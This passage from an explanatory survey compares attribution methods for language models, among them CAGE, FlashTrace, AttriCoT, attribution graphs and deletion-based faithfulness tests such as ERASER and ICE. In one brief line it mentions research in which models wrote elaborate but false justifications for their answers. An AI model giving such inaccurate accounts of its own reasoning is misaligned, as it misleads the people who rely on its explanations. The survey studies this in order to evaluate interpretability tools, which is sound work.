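The incomplete scores still ranked tokens usefully. For 91% of the words tested, removing the top-ranked tokens hurt the model's prediction more than removing tokens in random order, and for 78%, restoring them first helped more. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). A developer therefore shouldn't discard a ranking just because the scores fail to add up, or trust one just because they do. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only complete methods, so strictly it doesn't apply to integrated gradients on this model,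 but that is no reason to trust the map more.

This is a small study of one attribution method on very short answers, with only 60 questions in the completeness experiment. The exact shares could be quite different for a long report or another method. The paper's second model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model made by Nguyen's employer. Its gap mostly shrank as the number of points grew, but Nguyen doesn't present this as a fair comparison, since the two models differ in size, training and design. The main argument doesn't depend on the measurements, because "Le chien est noir" is enough to show that one method can give different maps of the same word.

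### Passing credit back to the prompt

Holding the prefix fixed avoids the fallacy but omits the prompt's influence on the prefix itself. Suppose the news article about the closed bridge leads a model to write "The bridge opened in 2019. Drivers have used it ever since." With the first sentence held fixed, a map for the second measures only what the article adds after the model has written "opened". The line about the closure may score close to zero, even though the mistake began with that line.

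Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a different remedy called CAGE. It lets the model's own text receive credit and then passes that credit back:

1. For each sentence the model wrote, use any attribution method to score all the earlier sentences, both in the prompt and in the answer.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
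3. Pass each generated sentence's share back to the sentences it drew on, until all the credit reaches the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, p₁ and p₂, and the model writes y₁ and then y₂. The first generated sentence, y₁, draws 0.8 on p₁ and 0.2 on p₂. The second, y₂, draws 0.1 on each prompt sentence and 0.8 on y₁. A map that shows only direct influence gives p₁ and p₂ the same colour. CAGE divides the 0.8 that went to y₁ in the proportions in which y₁ drew on the prompt:

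p₁: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

p₂: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26

For longer texts, CAGE does the same calculation for all sentences at once. If A is the table of direct shares and I is the identity table, the table of total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one intermediate sentence, the third through two, and so on. The sum always has a finite number of terms, because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

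Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, each time adding it to one of five existing attribution methods. They used three datasets. In Facts, the model reads nine statements from Wikipedia and lists three of them. Math contains word problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence." MorehopQA contains questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding the director of a film and then counting the letters in her first name.

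On Math, a good map should give credit to all the real sentences and none to the padding. Walker and Ewetz counted a real sentence as covered if it got between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, by 40% on average. The largest gains came where the original maps were poor. For one method on the smaller Qwen model, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44, which still leaves more than half of the real sentences outside the range. Some of the improvement may come from the measure itself, because evenly spread credit scores higher and passing credit through several sentences tends to spread it more evenly.

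CAGE also did better in all 120 comparisons based on deletion, though some of the differences are tiny. The average gains were 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math. Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE only with the direct versions of the same five methods, not with ContextCite or AT2, so the experiments don't show whether CAGE beats the strongest alternatives.

In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a model listed the second, third and fifth of five facts, and the map for its last two items also coloured the second fact. They take this as a sign that the model kept track of what it had already listed. But the model may just have been copying the format of its first item, which would produce the same map.

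### What CAGE assumes

CAGE rescales the scores for each sentence so that they always add up to 1. If removing one of two sentences lowers the log-probability by 0.02 and removing the other lowers it by 0.01, their shares become 0.67 and 0.33, although neither made much difference. The rescaling also leaves no share for what the model learned in training. In the pandas example, CAGE would attribute the whole answer to the prompt, even though the command may have come from training.

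CAGE also assumes that influence passes through a sentence in fixed proportions. Suppose y₁ is "The film came out in 2004 and Martha Coolidge directed it", and the model took the date from p₁ and the director from p₂. In y₂, the model counts the letters in "Martha". With the shares from the worked example, CAGE gives p₁ most of the credit for the count, although the count doesn't depend on the date. Scoring single words would help, but Walker and Ewetz worked with whole sentences, as most research on long contexts does. They defend the assumption as a common simplification and say that CAGE isn't meant to describe the model's internal computation.

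Removing negative scores also loses information. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) points out that a step with a negative score may be a wrong turn that the model needed to find the right solution. CAGE gives such a step no credit for the answer, so the part of the prompt that led to the step receives no credit through that step either.

Walker and Ewetz reply that negative scores make the calculation unstable. When they kept the negative scores, signs flipped from step to step and some values exploded. They also cite earlier methods that drop negative signals. One of these, guided backpropagation, is an awkward precedent because it failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights.

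In a test on 100 questions, Walker and Ewetz relaxed these rules. With sentence removal as the base method, the full version of CAGE was clearly best. With attention multiplied by integrated gradients, a version that didn't turn scores into shares did slightly better on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and all versions were equal on the 14-billion-parameter model. Walker and Ewetz describe the full version as consistently better, but their figures support that only for sentence removal.

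### Long reasoning

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this reasoning affects a map. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model looked up several facts scattered through a long text, and answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%.

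Ranking only the input tokens, with the reasoning left out, didn't solve the problem. Pan and colleagues measured what share of the relevant input tokens ranked in the top tenth. It was 26% without reasoning and below 10% with it, which is no better than a random ranking. Restricting a map to the prompt therefore prevents the self-attribution fallacy, but the remaining colours may be worthless.

The FlashTrace method first scores each reasoning token by its effect on the answer. It then treats the whole reasoning as a single target, weights each token by its score, and traces that target back to the input. This is fast because the information an attention head takes from a source token doesn't depend on which later token receives it. FlashTrace can therefore add up the attention weights, then do the slow calculation only once per source token. For a span of 5,000 tokens, it took less than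 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took more than 38 minutes.

FlashTrace normally takes only one such step back. If 0.8 of the answer's credit goes to the reasoning, and 0.7 of that goes to earlier parts of the reasoning, then 0.56 of the credit never reaches the input. Pan and colleagues found one step sufficient in their tests. When a model had to follow a value through a chain of variables, FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, while no other method got above 26%. In the hardest retrieval test, every method stayed below 8%. On ordinary mathematics problems, FlashTrace led only slightly on one of two deletion measures, scoring 0.348 against 0.354 for the next best method (lower is better).

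*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models that reason about pictures, following only a few strong paths can rank important evidence too low. In one picture, one such piece of evidence was an officer's cap, which the model's reasoning drew on in words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by its strongest path, and second by the sum of all paths.

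Their method, VTRACE, adds up the paths with

R = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where W is the table of direct scores and γ sets how much longer paths count. With γ equal to 1, this is CAGE's formula in another form, but VTRACE divides every score by the largest one in the table instead of turning each row into shares. It also measures how much the model's answer suffers without the image and without the text, and rescales the two sets of scores to match. In tests on six sets of visual problems, VTRACE beat seven other methods, including FlashTrace. Like CAGE, it discards negative scores.

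*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that removes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and measures how the log-probability of every later sentence changes. Scoring all pairs takes one run of the model per removed sentence. The scores measure the direct effect of one sentence on another, and AttriCoT doesn't trace these effects back through the reasoning to the prompt.

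Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. On school mathematics problems, it did 3% to 19% better in deletion tests than the better version of Thought Anchors, the closest competing method. Rankings of the earlier sentences that the models produced themselves when asked scored about half as well or worse. A model's own account of which steps mattered is therefore a poor substitute for measurement, at least in models of this size.

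The standard version of AttriCoT is a form of leave-one-out, so it can underrate information that appears more than once, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. Models often create this repetition by restating the question and their intermediate results as they reason.

The scores also show when models rely on the prompt. The prompt's influence was strong at the start of the reasoning, then fell, and usually rose again past the middle. The second peak came later for harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking a possible answer against the question, but haven't yet confirmed this.

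All these methods study a text that the model has already written. If a sentence were really missing, the model might reason differently and reach the same answer, or work out the missing fact again. Wei and colleagues distinguish their question from the question of what the model would write without the sentence. Answering the second question takes far more computation, because the model must write new continuations many times, but the answer is closer to what a developer wants to know before deleting a paragraph from a prompt.

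### Conversations with tools

The same problem arises in long conversations in which a model calls tools and acts on the results. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A direct map gives the top score to a message confirming that the booking has been cancelled, which doesn't mention insurance. The promise goes back to an earlier message in which the assistant had combined the customer's health reason with an insurance entry in the booking record.

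Tokengeist picks the three earlier messages that score highest for the promise, then repeats this for each of those that the assistant wrote, working back to what the user originally supplied. When it reaches a tool's result, it jumps to the message that called the tool. Across four open models, tracing back this way raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure agreement with the answer key and not with the model's internal causes, so the scores don't establish that the sources caused the answer. Other AI models produced the key, and people checked only part of it. In one of the two sets of conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's messages, but smaller open models supplied the attention weights. Even a version that only compared the meanings of messages found 77% of the sources in that set, up from 40% without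 the repeated steps. Much of the improvement therefore comes from following the conversation backwards, which works without any knowledge of the model that wrote it. The method is useful for checking what the refund promise is based on, but it mostly provides corroborating evidence.

### Steps that never appear in the text

Tracing credit through a model's writing can't reveal a step that the model didn't write down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas. A map from prompt to output can colour "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but it would look the same if the model had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

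Lindsey and colleagues studied the model through a more interpretable copy, built from 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a single concept. They drew a graph of the features that led to "Austin". Like Walker and Ewetz, they call this an attribution graph, but its intermediate points are features inside the model, whereas those in CAGE are pieces of written text. One path in the graph went from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Another led directly from Dallas towards Austin.

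They then tested the graph on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. This is strong evidence that the Texas step affects the answer.

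The difference could matter when a user edits the prompt, for example by adding "Imagine that Texas has moved its capital to Houston." A model that uses Texas as an intermediate step can apply the new information there, but one that relies on the shortcut may still answer "Austin". The original heat map doesn't show which is more likely.

CAGE, FlashTrace and AttriCoT can include Texas in their tables only if the model writes the word. Even then, the written step may not be what produced the answer. Wei and colleagues cite research in which models wrote elaborate but false justifications for their answers. A model could write "Dallas is in Texas" and still use the shortcut. It could also repeat the Texas step internally. Removing the written sentence would then barely change the answer, and a deletion method would score the sentence as unimportant.

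Spaces and punctuation may deserve some of the credit they receive, as another case from Lindsey and colleagues suggests. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Interfering with these features changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. An attention map that coloured the line break dark could therefore be accurate, but it wouldn't show the reader why the line break mattered.

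These internal graphs also have large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The interpretable copy doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so each graph is a hypothesis that needs tests like the Sacramento one. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can trace what information moved from one token to another but not why. In *Circuit Tracing*, a model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, probably because it worked mainly by directing the model's attention to other words.

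## Tests that delete the highlighted text

The evidence for ContextCite, AT2, CAGE and many other methods comes largely from tests in which researchers delete the text that a map marks as important, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. If the map is faithful, this should change the output more than deleting the same amount of other text. The test is easy to run and needs no human judges. But its results depend heavily on how researchers delete the text, and it tends to favour methods that also work by deleting text.

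### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the test its standard form. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each answer. It comes with two measures of faithfulness. If p(x) is the probability of the model's original answer given the full text x, and r is the highlighted part, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

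sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that deleting the highlighted text made the answer worse. A low sufficiency score is also good, despite the name, because it means the highlighted text was almost enough by itself to produce the answer.

In the museum example, either A or B is enough to raise the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9, and C is irrelevant. Three possible maps would score as follows:

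| Highlighted text | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| C only | 0 | 0.8 |

By comprehensiveness alone, a map that highlights A looks no better than one that highlights the café. Sufficiency separates them.

Both measures require a cut-off between highlighted and other text, so DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They reported random scores for comparison, since deleting any words can hurt a prediction. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention, 0.058 for random scores and 0.187 for LIME, a forerunner of ContextCite that also fits a linear formula to the results of random deletions.

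DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and offered their measures as a starting point. Researchers still use them. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies both measures to six language models, though with only seven prompts.

### Drop@k and LDS

Two further measures suit long contexts and generated answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both to test ContextCite. The top-k log-probability drop, or Drop@k, is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer when the k highest-scoring sources are missing:

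Drop@k = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q)

In the museum example, Drop@1 is zero for every map, because removing any one sentence leaves the probability at 0.9. Drop@2 is about 2.2 (log 0.9 − log 0.1) for a map that ranks A and B highest, and zero for a map that puts C in the top two.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. Researchers delete random sets of sources, add up the scores of the sources that remain, and check whether higher sums go with higher probabilities of the answer. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they put the deletions in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. With ContextCite's weights of 2.2 for A, 2.2 for B and 0 for C, the eight possible combinations give:

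| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B (2 combinations) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only one of A and B (4 combinations) | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Both A and B (2 combinations) | 4.4 | 0.9 |

The LDS here is 0.82. It is below 1 because the scores predict that a second copy of the year will help, but it doesn't. Leave-one-out gives all three sentences a score of zero, so it predicts the same result for every combination and the correlation can't be calculated.

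### Measures that resemble the methods

Trinh and colleagues used Drop@k and LDS to compare four attribution methods. These are their results on Hotpot QA for two models with 8 billion parameters, where higher is better throughout:

| Method | Qwen 3: Drop@1 | Qwen 3: LDS | Llama 3: Drop@1 | Llama 3: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 92.24 | 0.85 | 23.29 | 0.76 |
| ContextCite | 45.20 | 0.87 | 41.66 | 0.87 |
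| TracLLM | 88.65 | 0.81 | 22.32 | 0.71 |
| TokenShapley | 3.47 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

On Qwen, AttriBoT's Drop@1 is twice as high as ContextCite's, but ContextCite has the better LDS. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure resembles how one of the methods works. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one source, which is what Drop@1 measures. ContextCite fits its scores so that their sums predict the effects of random deletions, and LDS measures how accurate those predictions are. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which method scores better.

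The resemblance helps a method but doesn't guarantee it the best score. On Llama, ContextCite leads on both measures. This is odd because no method can beat exact leave-one-out on Drop@1. AttriBoT's shortcuts or some detail of the set-up must have lowered its score a lot. On another dataset, Natural Questions, the two methods score almost the same on Qwen, with a Drop@1 of 92.67 for AttriBoT and 92.12 for ContextCite.

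In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove that removing one word at a time gives the best possible result on two common deletion measures. One measures whether deleting the top word changes the model's decision, and the other whether the scores rank words in the same order as the effects of deleting them. They ask why anyone would use a different method if such a measure really captures faithfulness.

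Zhou and Shah then searched directly for the ranking of words that does best on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. On short film reviews, it scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.469 for removing one word at a time and 0.006 for random scores. They had worried that the search would merely exploit quirks of the measure or the model, but they found no strong evidence of this. The resulting maps also did well in tests where they knew which words mattered.

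A method designed to score well on a deletion measure is the right one for someone who wants to know what deletion does. But its high score adds little evidence that the map is right in any other sense, because one can always construct a measure that ranks a given method first. The same applies outside deletion tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some researchers treat completeness as a test of faithfulness, although methods designed to be complete pass it automatically.

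Like deletion methods, deletion measures can't show whether the model used a passage when deleting it barely changes the answer. In the pandas example, a method that gives the documentation a score near zero therefore passes the test. For this reason, Trinh and colleagues also tested the methods on models they had fine-tuned on particular facts, and the rankings changed.

The same limit appears in tests of models that return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) deletes the highlighted sentences, has the model write a new text, and uses a second model to judge whether the new text still implies the original statement. On Wikipedia biographies, deleting the sentences had a limited effect whichever method chose them. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to write plausible text from what it learned in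 training.

### Maps that keep more words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat each word as either highlighted or not, although a heat map has shades. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions that use the scores as probabilities. Soft-NS, the version of sufficiency, measures how much of the model's original output remains when high-scoring tokens are likely to be kept. A token with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being kept, and otherwise the software sets its embedding to zero. Soft-NC, the version of comprehensiveness, measures how much the output changes when high-scoring tokens are likely to be removed. Both compare the result with the output when every embedding is zero, and higher values are better.

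Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in these measures, which is that a map with higher scores keeps more words. In a ten-word prompt, a useless map that gives every word 0.8 keeps eight words on average, while a map that gives the decisive word 1 and the others 0.1 keeps about two. The useless map may do better on Soft-NS only because the model still has most of the prompt.

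This happened with real maps. On long film reviews, with Llama 3.1 as the model, Huang and Chan found:

| Map | Average words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which also keeps many words. Value zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking each token inside the network, came last.

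Huang and Chan fix this by making every map keep the same expected share of the words. They raise all the scores in a map to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53, without changing how the words rank. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

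After this correction, random scores fell to last place on Soft-NS for both Llama and Mistral. But the real methods became hard to tell apart, with seven of the nine maps within 0.02 of one another on each model. Only gradient times input ranked in the top three on both.

The correction worked less well for Soft-NC. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, 0.919 on the first and 0.520 on the second, but random scores still beat attention and value zeroing on the first model and two gradient methods on the second. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage, because Huang and Chan set the number of model layers it used, for each dataset and model, to whichever did best on these same measures. When they held the model's attention fixed during the test, no method clearly led on Soft-NC.

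Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. This matters more to users than the rankings do, because people who look at a heat map mostly notice the few darkest words, and for those words the maps had no clear advantage over chance. Huang and Chan can't yet tell whether the methods rank the wrong words highest or whether a model needs more than a few words to do its task.

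### Unnatural prompts

If deleting the most darkly highlighted tenth of a film review ruins the model's prediction, the deleted words may have mattered, or the gaps may have disrupted the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a model's response to such gaps can distort a score. They gave a text classifier a detector that recognises whether a text is whole, contains only the highlighted words or has lost them. Whole texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and maps stay the same. When the highlighted words are missing, the software sets the confidence in the original prediction to zero.

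On film reviews, adding the detector raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention maps and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random ones. With the detector, random maps scored higher than any real method had without it. Ordinary models don't contain such a detector, but the experiment shows that a deletion score can depend on how a model treats damaged text, which may have little to do with how it treats normal text.

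Damaged text does seem to be unusual input for modern language models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested a version of Gemma, an open model, that Google had trained to follow instructions. When researchers erased the important words or replaced them with a placeholder, the prompts were often unlike the model's normal input. Blocking attention to those words, as AT2 does in its training, didn't prevent this. The prompts stayed normal when another model replaced the words with natural alternatives. The choice among these techniques also affected which attribution methods performed best.

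Another remedy is to retrain the model on texts with words removed, so that gaps are familiar. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the test results may then not hold for the model people use. The retrained model may also learn to rely on other words that carry the same information, which would give a good map a low score.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes including randomly masked texts in the model's original training, much as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. The deletion test can then be run on that model rather than on a substitute.

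### ICE

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the model unchanged and compare each map with random selections of the same number of words. Deleting a random selection damages the prompt as much as deleting the highlighted words, so if damage alone explains the result, the map should do no better than the random selections.

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. An attention map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words, the probability is 0.72, and with no text at all it is 0.50. The share of the prediction that survives is

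(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

ICE repeats this with 50 random selections of words. If the map beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%, while a useless map would average about 50%. Even 92% is weak evidence for a single sentence, because by ICE's formula a random selection would do this well about 10% of the time (5/51). Averaging over hundreds of examples makes the method more informative.

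ICE also either deletes the remaining words or replaces them with stretches of text from other examples, filtered to remove words that would give away the answer. Replacement keeps the prompt at its normal length, though the new words may still push the model towards one answer.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient maps on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks and sentiment data in six other languages. They kept the top 20% of tokens. These are some of the win rates for attention maps:

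| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, does one sentence follow from another? | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |

The first row shows the most extreme case, in which the same maps of the same model score very well under deletion but worse than random under replacement. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median gap between the two methods was 1.7 percentage points, so the choice between them usually makes little difference but occasionally reverses the result. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text does more damage.

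Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and trusting a map more when the two agree. This is sensible, but they tested it on only a few cases. They also seem to have classed maps as truly faithful because of their high win rates, so those cases don't independently check the advice.

In 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and map, the win rate under deletion was below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these maps anti-faithful, meaning worse than random. Several were very close to 50%, though, and only two fell below the stricter 40% limit used in the paper's charts. Most of the 18 were gradient maps. In one clear failure, a gradient map for the sentence about the gorgeous movie picked out the word "a" and did worse than every random selection.

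The share of tokens kept can also change which kind of map scores higher. On German text with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gradient maps scored 54.5% and attention maps 47.2% when the test kept the top 10% of tokens. When it kept half, attention maps scored 66.6% and gradient maps 42.0%.

ICE also compared the maps with the words that people had marked as the reason for the right answer. On the sentence-pair task, the overlap between a map and the human marks had almost no correlation with the map's win rate (between −0.02 and 0.03 for three models and both kinds of map). Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are unrelated and need separate tests.

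The evidence for that conclusion comes from only one dataset. One of the three models was GPT-2, which got only 31% to 34% of the answers right in a related experiment, about what guessing among three options would get. There is little reason to expect the words that justify the right answer to matter to a model that is guessing. But DeYoung and colleagues had found a similar split with a stronger model. On film reviews, attention agreed with human marks better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), yet had lower comprehensiveness. So a map that looks right to people may still fail a deletion test.

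### What a passed test establishes

Guide Labs defines a map as faithful with respect to a particular kind of change if its scores predict the effects of that change within a stated margin and the model's training included inputs changed in the same way. Few of the models in these experiments meet the second condition. Still, the definition is a reminder that researchers should report the kind of deletion they used with each result.

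If deleting the text a map marks changes the output's probability more than deleting randomly selected text does, the marked text mattered more to that probability than other text, for that model and that deletion method. This is useful to a developer who wants to shorten a prompt by cutting whole passages. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewriting a passage, because the model can respond very differently to a replacement than to a gap.

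Most published results are also averages over hundreds of examples, so they don't show that any one map is right. Nguyen's gradient scores, for example, beat random removal for most words but not all. A developer can check one highlighted passage with leave-one-out, but this test misses information that appears more than once or that the model already knows.

Passing also doesn't show whether the text supports the answer. In the example of the misread bridge closure, a map that highlights the sentence about the closure should pass, even though that sentence doesn't support what the model wrote.

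## Tests in which the right answer is known

A deletion test can't fully settle whether a map is right, because nobody knows which part of the text the model used. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a piece of information to a text, making sure the model can't give its answer without it, and checking whether the map highlights it. The correct map then doesn't depend on how the model reacts to text with parts deleted, and mapping methods that work by deletion have no advantage.

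### Planted shortcuts

Early tests of this kind used text classifiers, which often learn shortcuts, simple rules that happen to work on the training data. Some classifiers of film reviews, for example, largely ignore the review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) taught classifiers shortcuts they had designed, by inserting invented tokens into real texts and changing each text's label to match. In the simplest version, a single token decided the label. In the harder versions, either a token decided the label only if another special token was also present, or the order of two tokens decided it.

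Bastings and colleagues checked that a classifier used the shortcut by training an identical one on the original data. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the first classifier got at least 99.7% right and the one trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. The other words evidently didn't help, so the first classifier must have relied on the planted tokens, and a faithful map should rank them highest.

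The results depended strongly on the type of model. With BERT, a language model from 2018, the top tokens of a gradient-norm map were almost always the planted ones, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. With an older recurrent network, the same method scored only about 0.5 in six of the nine. Gradient times input had perfect precision on the recurrent network when one token decided the label, but fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the label depended on two. Its precision on BERT never exceeded 0.59. Integrated gradients did much worse than the gradient norm on BERT, despite its theoretical guarantees, and using 1,000 points instead of 100 hardly helped.

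Precision also depended on small details. Averaging a token's slopes with their signs, instead of adding up their sizes, cut the precision of BERT's gradient maps to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once and tested only two-label classifiers, so their ranking of methods may not hold for models that write text. But their results are a good reason to retest a method on each new type of model.

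### A password in irrelevant text

Researchers don't have to retrain a language model if they plant a fact in the prompt that it can't have learned in training. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a made-up password in a long text and asked the model for it at the end. The prompt opens with general instructions, followed by passages on unrelated subjects, such as a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine. Somewhere among them is the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'."

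After confirming that the model answers "Yin", Zhang and colleagues use an attribution method to score every token of the prompt for its effect on that word. They rescale the scores to add up to 1 and calculate

Hit Ratio = (scores of the instructions, the password sentence and the question) / (scores of the whole prompt)

A perfect map would have a Hit Ratio of 100%. A map that scored every token equally would have a Hit Ratio equal to the relevant text's share of the prompt, which is 7.5% if 75 of 1,000 tokens are relevant.

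Zhang and colleagues tested gradients, AT2, AtMan and two methods that the earlier sections haven't covered. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for tokens by random sampling. TDD tracks how the model's predictions for the next word shift from one token of the prompt to the next. The main model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which can read only about 4,000 tokens, so the results for 10,000 tokens come from Mistral with 7 billion and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. These are some of the Hit Ratios, in percent (the last row is the researchers' own method, explained below):

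| Method | Llama 2, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2, 4,000 tokens | Mistral, 1,000 tokens | Mistral, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
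| Attention bias optimisation | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

Beyond about 2,000 tokens, several methods approach chance, which is shown in the first row. At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods put over 90% of the total score on text that has nothing to do with the password. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such maps can mislead people who use them on long prompts.

In one AT2 map, much of the misplaced colour fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods highlight tokens that attract attention rather than tokens that cause the answer. But some of that colour may be correct, because a model can store information about a sentence at a later full stop or line break, as Claude did when it planned its rhyme for "grab it". Since the model reads from left to right, words after the password could have carried it, but words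 before it could not. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many positions of the password, so their results don't separate the words before it from the words after it.

### Attention bias optimisation

Zhang and colleagues developed their proposed remedy from a second experiment, in which they hid three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", in the same text. The model usually gave the first one. They then added a number, called a bias, to the model's attention to the second password sentence. As they raised the bias, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, the probability of "Yin" fell, and the model's answer changed to "Vin".

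Attention bias optimisation (ABO) uses this effect to make maps. It gives each token of the prompt its own bias, αᵢ, which applies in every layer and every head. It then searches for the biases that minimise

−log p(answer | prompt, α) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

The first term is small when the biases make the answer likely. The second is a penalty that grows with each bias, and λ sets its strength. The function σ maps each bias to a number between 0 and 1. A token's bias therefore stays high only if extra attention to that token makes the answer noticeably more likely. The final biases are the attribution scores.

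Zhang and colleagues report that ABO is 10 to 30% more accurate than existing methods, meaning percentage points of the Hit Ratio. In each test with a one-token answer, ABO beat the best existing method by 7.5 to 25 points. That is a large improvement, but on the 10,000-token prompts ABO still puts about 85% of the score on irrelevant text.

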